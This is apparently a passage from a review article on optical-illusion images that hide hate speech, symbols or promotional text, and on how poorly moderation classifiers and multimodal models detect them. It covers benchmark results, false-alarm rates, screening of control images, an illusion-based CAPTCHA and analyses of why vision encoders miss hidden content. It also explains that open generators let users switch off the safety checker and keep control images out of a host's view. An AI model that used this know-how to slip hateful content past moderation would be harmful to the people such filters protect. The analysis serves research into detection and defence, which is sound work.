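The effect of hiding is clearest in the systems that recognized the plain control images. Gemini 2 is the fairer example because it wasn't used to select the messages. It detected almost nine in ten of the undisguised messages, but only 3.0% and 4.3% of the two kinds once they were hidden in a scene. GPT-4o's drop looks larger, from 100% on both kinds to 2.3% and 3.2%, but its perfect starting score is an artefact, because GPT-4o was used to select the messages. Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, dropped just as steeply.

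Most of the models did worse with the more explicit, step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.4% for both kinds of message. Only LLaVA-Next improved markedly, from under 1% with the direct questions.

A model might detect a hidden slur but fail to call it hateful, or decline to repeat it. To check this, Qu and colleagues asked open questions about what each image showed or concealed, and added 260 illusions that each hid a single digit. GPT-4o did best on the hateful content, naming the hidden speech in 5.6% of cases and the hidden symbol in 6.5%. Gemini 2 did best on digits, with 9.5%. Digits aren't offensive, so reluctance to name offensive content cannot explain these results. Unfamiliarity with the symbols cannot explain them either, because GPT-4o flagged far more of the same images after the researchers blurred them and raised the contrast.

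### Hits and false alarms

The accuracy that Qu and colleagues report is the share of hateful images that a system flagged, so a system that flagged every image would score 100%. To judge a moderation system, readers also need to know how often it flags harmless images, which the appendix gives for illusions that hide digits.

The best results look much worse when compared with those for harmless illusions. Q16 flagged 23% of the hateful illusions overall, but also 17% of the harmless ones. If the scenes in the two groups are comparable, roughly three quarters of its hits may have had nothing to do with the hidden message. Some of the harmless illusions, which hide digits, show things that a detector of unsafe images might flag anyway, such as a castle on fire.

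The results for plain and faint messages also suggest that Q16 was not responding mainly to the message. It caught 23.4% of the plain hate speech and 19.1% of the faint, and 25.8% of the plain symbols and 19.0% of the faint. A classifier responding mainly to the message should do far better when the message is obvious, but Q16 did only slightly better. It flagged faint messages hardly more often than it flagged digits.

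Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error by averaging the share of harmful images caught and the share of harmless images passed. For Q16 that is

(23 + 83) / 2 = 53%

Chen and Soydaner (2026) argue in *Now You See the Hate* that moderation systems should be scored on both the harmful images they catch and the harmless ones they pass, rather than on catches alone, because a useful system must also accept harmless look-alikes. A system that never flags anything scores 50% on this measure, since it catches no harmful images and passes all the harmless ones. Gemini 2 scores 52%, while GPT-4o and LLaVA-Next both score 50%.

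LLaVA-Next's apparent lead among the multimodal models therefore disappears, because it flagged 10.2% and 9.0% of the hateful illusions but also 9% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 8.7% of the hate speech in plain view, slightly less than when the words were hidden, which makes little sense if it was reading them. Most likely the long prompt made it answer "yes" more often, whatever the image contained. This is an inference, since Qu and colleagues do not specify which prompt they used for the digits.

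Gemini 2's few hits look more like real detections. It caught 7.2% of the hate speech and 5.4% of the symbols in pictures where people see the message at once, but none of the 540 faint messages, and it raised no false alarms on digits.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in a balanced test, because most illusions that people post are harmless art. Suppose a platform ran Q16 on 10,000 illusions, of which 100 were hateful. At the rates above, it would flag 23 of the hateful images and about 1,680 of the harmless ones. A human reviewer would have to check more than 70 harmless images for each hateful one, and Q16 would miss the other 77 hateful images.

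### Newer systems

The multimodal models in this test date from 2023 to early 2025, and Q16 is older. Later models may do better, but Chen and Soydaner did not test this when they returned to the same images in July 2026. They used the 2025 figures as their baseline and did not run newer moderation systems on the images.

Commercial classifiers are also only one part of moderation on a large platform. Platforms act on user reports, employ human moderators and may run their own models. Qu and colleagues tested services that are publicly available online, so their results do not show what share of hateful illusions would stay up on a particular site.

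More recently, *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 30 undisguised hateful pictures of people from Wikimedia Commons. GPT-5.5 flagged all of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash 97%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 83% and Q16 80%. OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon's Rekognition flagged none. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, whose control images showed isolated words and symbols rather than demeaning scenes. Still, general multimodal models again recognized overt hate, and dedicated commercial services again missed it.

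GPT-5.5's perfect score on 30 images does not rule out occasional failures, because a detector that misses one picture in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30. GPT-5.5 did worse when Chu and colleagues tested 4,370 hateful pictures with cartoon animals in place of people. It caught 73.9% of these, and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 42.5%. The content of these pictures is visible without squinting, so even strong models can miss hateful content in plain view when it takes an unusual form.

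### Checking the control image

When Qu and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion's safety checker back on, it blocked 3.0% of all 1,860 images, or about 56. It did detect some of the messages. It flagged 6.9% of the images with plain hate speech, 0.8% of those with faint hate speech, and almost none of the 289 without a legible message. But it had flagged 15 of the 23 texts when they appeared as plain control images, so embedding them in the finished pictures hid most of what it could otherwise recognize.

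A company that runs a generator on its own servers could check the control image that the user uploads and refuse the request before generating anything. The prompt may describe only a forest, and the finished picture may look like one, but the control image shows the hidden message alone and in full contrast.

The choice of checker would matter a lot. Of the 62 control images that Qu and colleagues used, Omni would have stopped two, while Gemini 2 would have stopped 55 (20 of the 23 texts and 35 of the 39 symbols). Running a multimodal model on every request takes more computing power than running a small classifier, but the extra check is probably practical for a service that is about to generate an image anyway. For written messages, the service could also use ordinary text recognition and compare the result with a list of slurs and slogans.

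These figures don't show the rate of false alarms on control images, because all 62 control images were hateful and the harmless digits in the appendix were finished illusions rather than control images. Real users would upload logos, initials, QR codes and drawings, some of which resemble hate symbols by accident. A service would need to test its checker on such material before using it.

The method is also better suited to hateful content than to advertising. A slur is objectionable wherever it appears, but a web address on a white background could belong to a legitimate business that wants an eye-catching poster. The promotional strings that Peng and colleagues collected broke a platform's rules because of what they advertised and where they appeared. The generator's operator would often have no way of knowing what a string advertises or where the image will appear.

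The larger gap is that people can make these images without a hosted service. Stable Diffusion and QR Code Monster are free to download, and no company sees the control image when users run them on their own computers. Users can also switch off the safety checker, as Qu and colleagues did in their experiment. Their threat model assumes an adversary with full access to the generator, which is realistic for anyone with a suitable graphics card.

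ADL acknowledges that open models are harder to regulate than closed ones. It recommends that companies hosting them check whether a model's makers trained it to spread hate. Such an audit could catch a model trained on extremist imagery, but it would not flag QR Code Monster, a tool for decorative QR codes. The harmful content is in the control image, which the host never receives.

Screening by hosted services would therefore stop casual misuse but not determined users. The site where those users post the result receives only the finished picture. It can block further copies of an image that a moderator has identified, but the same control image yields a different picture with every new prompt. Qu and colleagues made 30 scenes from each message and could have made 30 more by listing more places.

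## Can current multimodal models read the hidden content?

Current multimodal models read very little of the hidden content when they receive only the original image. On two benchmarks from 2026, people scored about 99 out of 100, while leading models scored between 3 and 24. The gap depends partly on how researchers chose their images and marked the answers. People also did badly on one older benchmark.

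Qu and colleagues mostly asked models whether an image was hateful, so a model had to find the hidden message and then judge it. The benchmarks in this section test only whether a model can identify the hidden content.

### Shapes, animals and words

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduces IllusionBench, a set of 32,505 images in which the parts of a scene form an abstract shape. The shapes come from 16 kinds of everyday object, logos from 21 brands, and 456 emoji in six categories such as animals. Each shape appears in 11 kinds of scene, including an ocean and a medieval village.

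The models had to choose from a fixed set of answers, and a response counted as correct if it contained the name of the shape. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and several open models of the time, named the shape in 10% to 30% of images. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time for the objects, 5% for the logos and 17% for the emoji categories, so some of the lower scores may not reflect any recognition. Nearly every model named the scene more often than the shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar bias in other vision networks tested on the object images. Those networks responded to the scene about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for networks whose training imitated the way human sight develops.

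Human annotators recognized between 95.6% and 97.2% of the shapes. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the models' scores, because the annotators had seen instructions and worked examples, while the models had only a prompt.

*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) has three sets of images, which hide handwritten digits, items of clothing or animals, with ten classes in each set. An eleventh class, "No illusion", tests whether a model can tell if an image hides anything. A fourth set hides strings of three to five characters. GPT-4o did best on the hidden digits, but the models still did much worse on these than on plain digits.

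The models in both studies are now out of date, but researchers still use the images. Tu and colleagues gave some of them to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025, which recognized 34.0% of the animals, 22.0% of the digits and 8.5% of the clothing. On similar scenes that hid a single large character, it scored 4.8%. A rough outline is often enough to tell an elephant from a snake, but a 6 and an 8 differ by one short stroke, so a benchmark of animals will make a model look better at reading hidden content than a benchmark of text will.

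HC-Bench, introduced in *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), is much smaller, with 112 images, half hiding text and half hiding objects. Half of the texts are in Latin script and half in other scripts, mainly Chinese, and they include rare words such as "Wyvern". Answers had to match the text exactly, but for objects the general category was enough, so "face" was correct for any person. Li and colleagues asked 11 models directly what the images contained, and none identified more than three of the 56 objects or one of the 56 texts.

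The two benchmarks from 2026 are IlluChar, by Tu and colleagues, and SquintBench, by Peng and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Hidden content | Images | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllusionBench (Hemmat and colleagues) | Objects, logos, emoji | 32,505 | Name of the shape appears in the answer |
| Illusory VQA (Rostamkhani and colleagues) | Digits, clothing, animals, short strings | 6,886 for testing | Right class, or errors in the transcription |
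| HC-Bench (Li and colleagues) | Words and objects | 112 | Exact text, or right category of object |
| IlluChar (Tu and colleagues) | Digits, letters, Chinese characters | 3,613 | Right or wrong |
| SquintBench (Peng and colleagues) | Web domains, contact details, slogans | 1,076 | ANLS, with partial credit |

### Characters in scenes and in noise

Each IlluChar image comes with a plain version that shows the same characters in black on white. This is a useful control, because a model that cannot read a complicated Chinese character in the plain version will not read it hidden in a landscape either.

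Tu and colleagues used two kinds of background. In 1,053 images, Stable Diffusion built a realistic scene around the characters: traditional Chinese buildings, a futuristic city or a valley in winter. In the other 2,560, the characters differ from a patterned background only in a detail such as the width of stripes or the size of dots.

The table shows the percentage of images that each model read correctly. In the "large" images one character fills most of the picture, and in the "small" images each character is at most 150 pixels across in a picture 1,000 pixels wide.

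| Reader | Plain characters | Large, in patterns | Small, in patterns | All sizes, in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 0.6 | 48.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 0.9 | 55.4 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 1.3 | 75.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 1.7 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ten people | not tested | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

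The models read 87.5% to 97.7% of the plain characters but only 3.3% to 5.2% of those in realistic scenes. The question told them that the image contained something and asked what it was, so they didn't fail for lack of a reason to look.

Some of the few correct answers are probably lucky guesses. The dataset uses 232 characters (10 digits, 52 upper- and lower-case letters and 170 Chinese characters) and has 232 large images for each background, apparently one per character. A model that knew the full list and guessed at random among characters of the right type would, on average, get one digit, one letter and one Chinese character right, or 3 out of 232 (1.3%). The models scored between 2.4% and 4.7% on the large characters in scenes, so they probably recognized a few of them.

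In patterned backgrounds, most of the models read small characters far better than large ones. GLM-4.5V scored 75.7% on small characters and 1.3% on large ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.4% and 1.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception and read almost nothing at either size. In realistic scenes, the models also tended to do slightly better with small characters, but none exceeded 13.3%. About two thirds of the scene images contain large characters, so the averages in the last column mostly reflect results on large characters, the hardest case.

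Larger models were not much better at reading the characters in scenes. Tu and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy on the characters in scenes stayed between 2.4% and 4.4%, with no clear trend, although accuracy on the plain characters rose from 83.6% for the smallest model to 97.7% for the largest. Asking a model to imagine squinting or standing farther away also made little difference. The best result in scenes with that prompt was 6.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

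The human score of 99.0% is a best case, since people had unlimited time and saw only legible images. But even after a one-second look, people scored 60%, more than ten times any model's score on the realistic scenes.

### Images from a moderation system

Peng and colleagues tested newer models on images that people had posted. On the original images, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.33 on ANLS, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.15, Claude Opus 5 22.26 and Qwen3-VL-235B 24.44. Qwen3.5-9B, the small open model they studied most closely, scored slightly higher than any of these, at 26.50. People scored 98.6.

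In its usual form, ANLS gives each string the score

s = 1 − d / L if d / L is less than 0.5, and otherwise s = 0

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the transcription into the true text, and L is the length of the longer of the two. A model that gets two characters wrong in an eight-character web address scores 0.75. If it gets five wrong, it scores nothing. Peng and colleagues match the strings before scoring them, so a model loses no credit for listing them in a different order.

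The human annotators transcribed all the text in each image, visible as well as hidden, so Claude Opus 5's score of 22 does not mean that it read 22% of the hidden text. For example, if a profile photo has an ordinary caption and a hidden web address that count equally, a model that reads the caption perfectly but misses the address scores 50.

The breakdown of failures gives some idea of where the points came from. Claude Opus 5 scored zero on 744 of the 1,076 images, so its whole average comes from the other 332. On those it must have averaged about 72:

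22.26 × 1,076 / 332 ≈ 72

The same calculation gives about 75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 260 images and 69 for GPT-6 Astra on 129. The models transcribed most of the text in a minority of the images and got no credit for the rest. Some of the images they transcribed may contain mainly visible text, and others may have an unusually obvious hidden message, but the overall scores don't distinguish between these cases.

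At least one model can read some hidden text. Peng and colleagues also generated 200 images with hidden random strings, and Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct string for 26.0% of them. Visible captions can't explain this result, because an answer counted only if it contained the hidden string. The model did much better on the scenes for which they varied the conditioning strength, so results evidently depend heavily on the set of generated images.

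### Wrong text, no text and "cannot read"

The three commercial models also failed in different ways. The table sorts the images on which each scored zero.

| Model | Images scoring zero | Wrong text | Empty answer | Said it could not read or view the image | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 947 | 365 | 19 | 561 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 744 | 307 | 437 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 816 | 371 | 445 | 0 | 0 |

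GPT-6 Astra's very low score therefore partly reflects how it responds. In more than half of its failures, it answered that it could not read the text or view the image. In some of these cases, it may have detected something without giving a reading. ANLS gives no credit for such answers, but a moderation system could send the image to a human reviewer. An empty answer is worse for moderation because it indicates that there is nothing to review.

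The ranking also depends on the script. Peng and colleagues scored Chinese and Latin characters separately on the 1,035 images that mix them, and all the models did better on the Latin letters. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-9B were almost level on Latin letters, at 33.48 and 33.49, but Qwen3.5-9B led on Chinese characters, 24.27 to 14.28. Its small overall lead therefore probably reflects better knowledge of Chinese rather than a better ability to see hidden text.

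### Images that a model had already missed

SquintBench was meant to document model failures, and its images seem to have been chosen for that purpose. Peng and colleagues write that showing the problem in practice "requires real model failures" and describe the benchmark as a collection of failures from deployment. In the cases it is based on, the reviewing model reported no text in images where people could read some. Peng and colleagues do not describe the selection in enough detail to show whether every image had to meet that condition.

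If it did, the benchmark exaggerates how often models miss hidden text in general. Images that the reviewing model read correctly would have been left out, and models with similar training probably find the remaining images hard too. Selection also raises the human score, since an image whose text nobody could read would have had no transcription to include. Choosing images this way almost guarantees a wide gap between the human and model scores.

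Peng and colleagues do not name the reviewing model, but they tested models from four companies, so it can't have been all of them. The low scores therefore still show that many models fail. They do not measure what share of the hidden text on a platform a model would catch.

IlluChar is less exposed to this problem. Tu and colleagues removed images that people couldn't read, but didn't remove any because a model had read them. However, they chose backgrounds they had found to produce strong illusions. IlluChar therefore gives a better estimate of how often models fail on a given type of image, but SquintBench is better evidence that they fail on images people really post.

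### Two very different results from HC-Bench

Models do better when they receive a reduced view, but the two papers that tested this on HC-Bench differ widely on how much better. Li and colleagues report near-perfect scores, while Peng and colleagues found that newer models still missed most of the text in the same 56 text images.

| Study and reader | Image | Hidden text read correctly |
|---|---|---|
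| Li and colleagues, 11 models | Original, direct question | 0–1.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 11 models | Original, with the answer as a hint | 0–5.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 11 models | Shrunk to 32–128 pixels | 91.1–100% |
| Peng and colleagues, four models | Original | 1.8–5.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, four models | One eighth of the original width and height | 12.5–33.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, four models | 40 by 40 pixels | 8.9–25.0% |
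| Peng and colleagues, two people | Squinting allowed | 35.7% on average |

Image size explains little of this. The originals are 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side, so reducing them to an eighth gives 64 to 180 pixels, mostly within the range that Li and colleagues used. The 40-pixel version is also within that range, and the models did no better on it. Peng and colleagues note that their models' software enlarges very small images to about 256 by 256 pixels before the vision encoder receives them. This could affect the result, but enlarging an image does not remove the coarse structure that forms the letters.

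The scoring rules also appear similar. Li and colleagues required an exact match for text and checked the answers by hand. Peng and colleagues' percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 56, which suggests that they too marked each answer either right or wrong.

The two studies used different prompts. Li and colleagues first asked an open question, such as whether the image contained any other hidden content. If the model failed, they asked a second question that included the answer, such as whether the image contained the word "POLO". A model can pass this second test by saying yes. It is unclear whether they also used these hints with the shrunken images. They write that they gave a hint whenever the first question failed, without clearly excluding the shrunken images, but elsewhere they write that they showed the models those images with the original prompt. Peng and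 colleagues' transcription instruction contains no candidate answer and allows the model to report that there is no text.

Hints did not help with the original images, where the models nearly always denied that the word was there. They could matter much more with a shrunken image, because once some strokes are visible, a model that could not have named the word unaided may agree when someone suggests it. Li and colleagues did not include false hints, so their test cannot distinguish a model that recognizes the word from one that agrees more readily when the image is small and blurry.

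The human result makes it harder to believe that the models got near-perfect scores by reading the images unaided. Peng and colleagues' two readers recovered only about 20 of the 56 texts, even though they were free to squint. Some of the texts may have been in scripts the readers did not know. But LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, supposedly read 51 of them after the images were shrunk, which would have to include at least 23 of the 28 in non-Latin scripts. Hints that contained the answer are the most likely explanation, although the paper does not give enough detail to prove it. Separate scores for the direct question would show whether the hints were responsible.

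Without the hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro read 33.9% of the texts, the most of the four models tested with a reduced view and almost as many as the two people. Much of the text in HC-Bench is hard for people too, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether models can match ordinary human reading.

### A test to tell people from machines

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it should be easy for people and hard for machines. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) argued in *IllusionCAPTCHA* that existing puzzles are no longer much easier for people than for machines. GPT-4o solved 77% of the simplest text puzzles they collected, while only 30% of the human participants passed the image puzzles at the first attempt and 22% passed the reasoning puzzles.

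IllusionCAPTCHA shows the user a hidden-content illusion and four descriptions. The image might look like a forest but hide a simple word such as "sun" or a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower. One description names the hidden content, another names the visible scene, and the other two describe that scene at length, because language models tend to choose long descriptions. The question asks for the "true and detailed" answer, which is meant to encourage people to look again and machines to choose a long description.

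Of 23 people, 20 passed on the first attempt and two more on the second. Participants failed mainly because they recognized a television character but did not know its name. In a separate test without the puzzle, ten people correctly identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden pictures.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified none of the hidden content in 30 images, whether they answered at once or reasoned step by step. Ding and colleagues required specific answers, such as the name of a bridge rather than just "bridge". With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o could make out the shape of a hidden character but not name it. On the multiple-choice puzzle, the models always chose the options designed as bait, even on a second attempt.

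The samples are small, so 20 successes out of 23 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 68% to 95%, and zero out of 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. The multiple-choice test is also weaker than the 0% pass rate suggests. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time, and the models did worse only because they chose options that describe the visible scene. Since three of the four options describe that scene, a program could find the answer by ruling them out, without seeing the hidden content.

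### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Ding and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their result doesn't show how well current models perform. The text images in HC-Bench allow a rough comparison between generations. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read none of the 56 original images. In 2026, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra read one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each read three. The two studies used different prompts, and a change of one to three images could easily be due to chance.

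Peng and colleagues also tested the four models on the short strings from *Illusory VQA*, which they scored by word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the true text, so lower is better and an empty answer scores 100. All four models did worse than an empty answer, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 119.60 and the other three between 166.50 and 190.13.

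On AdvOCR, another set of hidden-text images, GPT-6 Astra scored 11.1% and the other three models scored 3.7% each. GPT-6 Astra scored lowest of the four on SquintBench but highest on these two sets, so no model leads consistently.

The gap has therefore hardly narrowed for models given only the original image. But a CAPTCHA must also resist programs that process the image before passing it to a model. In Tu and colleagues' tests, adding blurred and shrunken copies of the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the realistic scenes from 3.8% to 77.2%, not far below the 87% of people who passed IllusionCAPTCHA on their first attempt.

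## Why do models miss what people can see?

Blurring an image removes information, yet it can help a model read a string that it missed in the original. The original must therefore have contained enough information to read the string, but the model failed to use it. The failure could occur at several stages. The vision encoder may not represent the string in its features, the layers that turn those features into visual tokens may discard it, or the language model may receive it and still answer that the image contains no text.

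### An encoder trained on captions

Qu and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and CLIP measures how well a picture and a text match by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Q16, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and the LLaVA models all use CLIP's image encoder.

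The researchers computed embeddings for illusions that hid written messages and plotted them with similar vectors close together. Images of the same scene formed clusters, whatever word they hid. The embeddings were also closer to the scene's description than to the message's text. For a picture of a collapsed building that hid a misogynist symbol, they mapped which patches CLIP relied on when matching the picture to a given word. The maps for "Truck" and "Red Bricks" highlighted the right places, but those for "Female Symbol" and "Misogyny" did not highlight the hidden shape.

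Qu and colleagues suggest three reasons. CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions from the web, most of them older than this kind of illusion. Its training rewarded image embeddings that matched the caption, and people write captions about whatever stands out. Finally, CLIP computes one fixed embedding per image, whereas a person can look again in a different way.

One of their experiments counts against the last reason. After they retrained all of CLIP to separate hateful illusions from harmless ones, the best version classified 94% of the test images correctly, although it still computed a single fixed embedding. What CLIP learned in training therefore seems to matter more than the fixed embedding, at least for a limited set of messages.

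The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look. Stable Diffusion interprets its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so its pictures are likely to match those prompts well when CLIP is the judge. A strong match with the scene also doesn't rule out a faint trace of the message. Suppose an embedding has a component of 10 in the direction of the scene and a component of 1 in the direction of the message, at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity is then

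10 / √101 ≈ 0.995

with the scene and only about 0.10 with the message. On the map, the scene would determine where the image lands. But if images without the message have a component close to 0 in that second direction, a classifier that uses only that direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

Qu and colleagues trained a simple classifier of this kind on embeddings from the unmodified CLIP. It distinguished hateful from harmless illusions 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. CLIP's features evidently contain some trace of the message, but little that a simple classifier can use.

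### Fine detail and attention

Tu and colleagues started from the images themselves. They measured fine detail with the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves:

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/H + vy/W))

I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, and H and W are the height and width of the picture. The size of F(u, v) gives the strength of the wave that repeats u times in one direction and v times in the other. To get the energy at a frequency r, they added up the squared strengths of all waves with about r cycles per image, whatever their direction:

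E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², for all u and v with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

The illusions had much more energy than plain black characters on white in two bands of spatial frequency, a middle one from 300 to 400 cycles per image and a high one from 500 upwards. The comparison also included a low band of up to 100 cycles. The images are 1,000 pixels wide, so strokes 20 pixels wide with gaps of the same width make 25 cycles, well inside the low band.

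That comparison explains little by itself, because any photograph has more fine detail than a black character on a blank page, and current models read signs and labels in photographs well. Waves as fine as those in the middle and high bands also carry very little of the energy in real images, as the moderation images described earlier show. If such detail causes the failure, the encoder must respond to it far more strongly than its energy would suggest.

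An experiment on attention provides better evidence. Attention weights determine how much each image patch's features draw on the other patches. Tu and colleagues combined the weights in a CLIP encoder into a map of the image, took the 20% of the map with the highest scores, and measured how much of it lay on the characters. The share was nearly 100% for plain characters but 59.6% for the illusions. It rose to 73.7% as they filtered out more of the fine detail and kept the coarse structure, and to 88.3% when they also shrank the filtered picture and placed it on a white canvas of the original size. They call this pattern high-frequency attention bias, and they found the same trend in the attention maps of Qwen3-VL-8B.

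The rise to 73.7% is the most convincing of these figures, because the filter left the coarse shape of the character unchanged. The 88.3% is harder to interpret, because a blank margin contains nothing to draw attention away from the character. At 59.6%, most of the strongest attention was already on the characters, yet models read only a few percent of them in realistic scenes, so attention in the right place is evidently not enough for reading.

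The size of the characters also matters. On the same patterned backgrounds, Qwen3-VL-8B read nearly half of the small characters but almost none of the large ones, so texture alone can't explain the difference. The large set consists mostly of Chinese characters, which are harder to read, but the model read 87.1% of that set in plain black and white.

How far a character extends across the grid of visual tokens probably matters too. Qwen3-VL-8B uses about 960 visual tokens for one of these images, in a grid of roughly 31 by 31. A small character is at most five tokens wide, while a large one is about 19 or more. To recognize a large character, the model has to combine evidence from many regions that each contain little except texture.

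### Looking for traces with a linear probe

Peng and colleagues asked what the features of a newer encoder contain. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B and used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features. The network itself stays unchanged. For each image, they averaged the features of all N patches and passed the average h̄ to the probe:

h̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h̄ + b))

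Here hᵢ is the set of features for patch i, and p is the estimated probability that the image contains hidden text, or a particular character. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. It can only weigh features and add them up, so a good score means that the information is present in an easily usable form.

The researchers tested each probe on images it had not been trained on and scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random image with the text or character above a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

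To test for the presence of text, they used the 500 matched pairs described earlier, in which the image without text comes from a plain black control image. As a check, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and these scored between 0.47 and 0.52. To test for the identity of the characters, they made two sets of 500 images. Each image hides two or three characters, taken from a list of ten Chinese characters in one set and ten Latin letters in the other. The identity scores are averages over the ten characters in a list.

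The table shows the results at five depths in the encoder. The last column converts the best score into the number of standard deviations between the two groups of images, assuming the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the probe had to detect | Best AUC | Average AUC over five depths | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hidden text | 0.981 | 0.969 | 2.9 |
| A particular Chinese character | 0.718 | 0.676 | 0.8 |
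| A particular Latin letter | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.4 |

Even at the depth where it performed worst, with an AUC of 0.956, the probe nearly always distinguished images with hidden text from images without it. But it provided only weak evidence about which characters the text contained.

In the test for presence, the probe may have responded to large-scale contrast or overall brightness rather than to text. The generator follows light and dark areas in the control image, and a black control image contains no pattern, so the two images in a pair differ in more than text. A third set of images with a meaningless pattern, such as scrambled strokes, would show whether the probe had detected text in particular.

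The identity scores may be too low for a different reason. Averaging the patches discards most of the information about their arrangement, which is needed to distinguish two characters with similar amounts of ink. The encoder could contain more information about the characters than this kind of probe can extract.

### Averaging only the right patches

Peng and colleagues made the control images, so they knew which patches lay on the strokes. When they averaged only those patches, the identity score was 0.774 at the depth where the earlier probe had done best.

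The selected patches form the shape of the character, so if their features also encode their positions, the probe could identify the character from the shape of the selection without learning anything from the picture. The researchers added two controls to check for this. When they moved the selection to a different part of the image, keeping its shape and number of patches, the score was 0.649. When they picked the same number of patches at random from the area around the text, the score was 0.684.

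The exact selection beat both controls, so the patches on the strokes contain information about the character that their surroundings lack. The evidence that rough location helps is weaker. Random patches from the area around the text did better than the same number from the whole image, but their score of 0.684 is no better than the 0.718 that averaging every patch gave for Chinese characters. The shifted selection also scored well above chance, perhaps because it partly overlapped the strokes or because its shape still revealed something about the character.

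Peng and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these regions when it reads. In 200 images with hidden strings, they replaced the visual tokens on and around the strokes with the average of the image's other tokens. The share of strings that the model read correctly fell from 26.0% to 15.0%. Replacing the same number of background tokens lowered it only to 24.5%. The model's few successes therefore depended partly on the tokens on and around the strokes. Some successes survived the replacement, possibly because the encoder mixes information between patches and spreads traces of the strokes to tokens farther away.

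### Too much detail or too many tokens?

Li and colleagues attribute models' failure to see the hidden content to redundancy among the visual tokens of large images. They measure redundancy as the share of tokens that are nearly identical to others, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In their view, attention spreads over many tokens of repeated texture, which masks the response to the hidden content. Comparing an original with a shrunken copy can't confirm this, because shrinking an image removes fine detail and can also reduce the number of tokens.

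On SquintBench, Peng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of blurring from that of using fewer tokens. They first blurred the images at full size, which kept the median at 400 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.4 without the blur, and blurring added 5.2 to 14.4 points, depending on its strength. Limiting the input to 64 tokens gave a score of 29.2, and stronger blurring with the same 64 tokens raised it to 67.0.

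Both comparisons that kept the number of tokens constant show that fine detail interferes with reading. Cutting the tokens from about 400 to 64 added less than 3 points, and even that gain may not come from having fewer tokens, because combining an image into 64 tokens also changes its fine detail.

The number of tokens may still matter when the image is also blurred. Blurring added at most 14.4 points with the full number of tokens but 37.8 points with 64 tokens. The blur strength differed between the two cases, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to the tokens. Peng and colleagues therefore describe fine detail as a major cause and the number of tokens as a possible secondary one.

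Low contrast is a less likely explanation. Raising local contrast without removing texture left the score at 25.9. Smoothing the texture while preserving edges raised it to 32.2, and reducing the picture to three brightness levels, which also flattens texture, raised it to 37.2.

Removing only the middle frequencies cut the score to 11.2. This may be because the hidden strokes depend on those frequencies, or because the filter damaged the visible captions, which SquintBench also scores. The gains from blurring are easier to interpret, because blurring can hardly make a visible caption easier to read.

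### From the encoder to the answer

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that visual information disappears before the language model starts to reason. They distinguish a loss in the encoder from a loss in the projection, the step that converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use:

‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj

Here z* is the ideal set of features for the task, and z̃ is what can be recovered from the converted features. The two terms on the right are the losses in the encoder and in the projection. Gao and colleagues suggest that the projection keeps what is easy to put into words, such as the kind of object shown, and drops stroke-level detail and geometry. If so, reasoning in text cannot restore that detail, which fits the finding that prompting a model to imagine squinting doesn't work.

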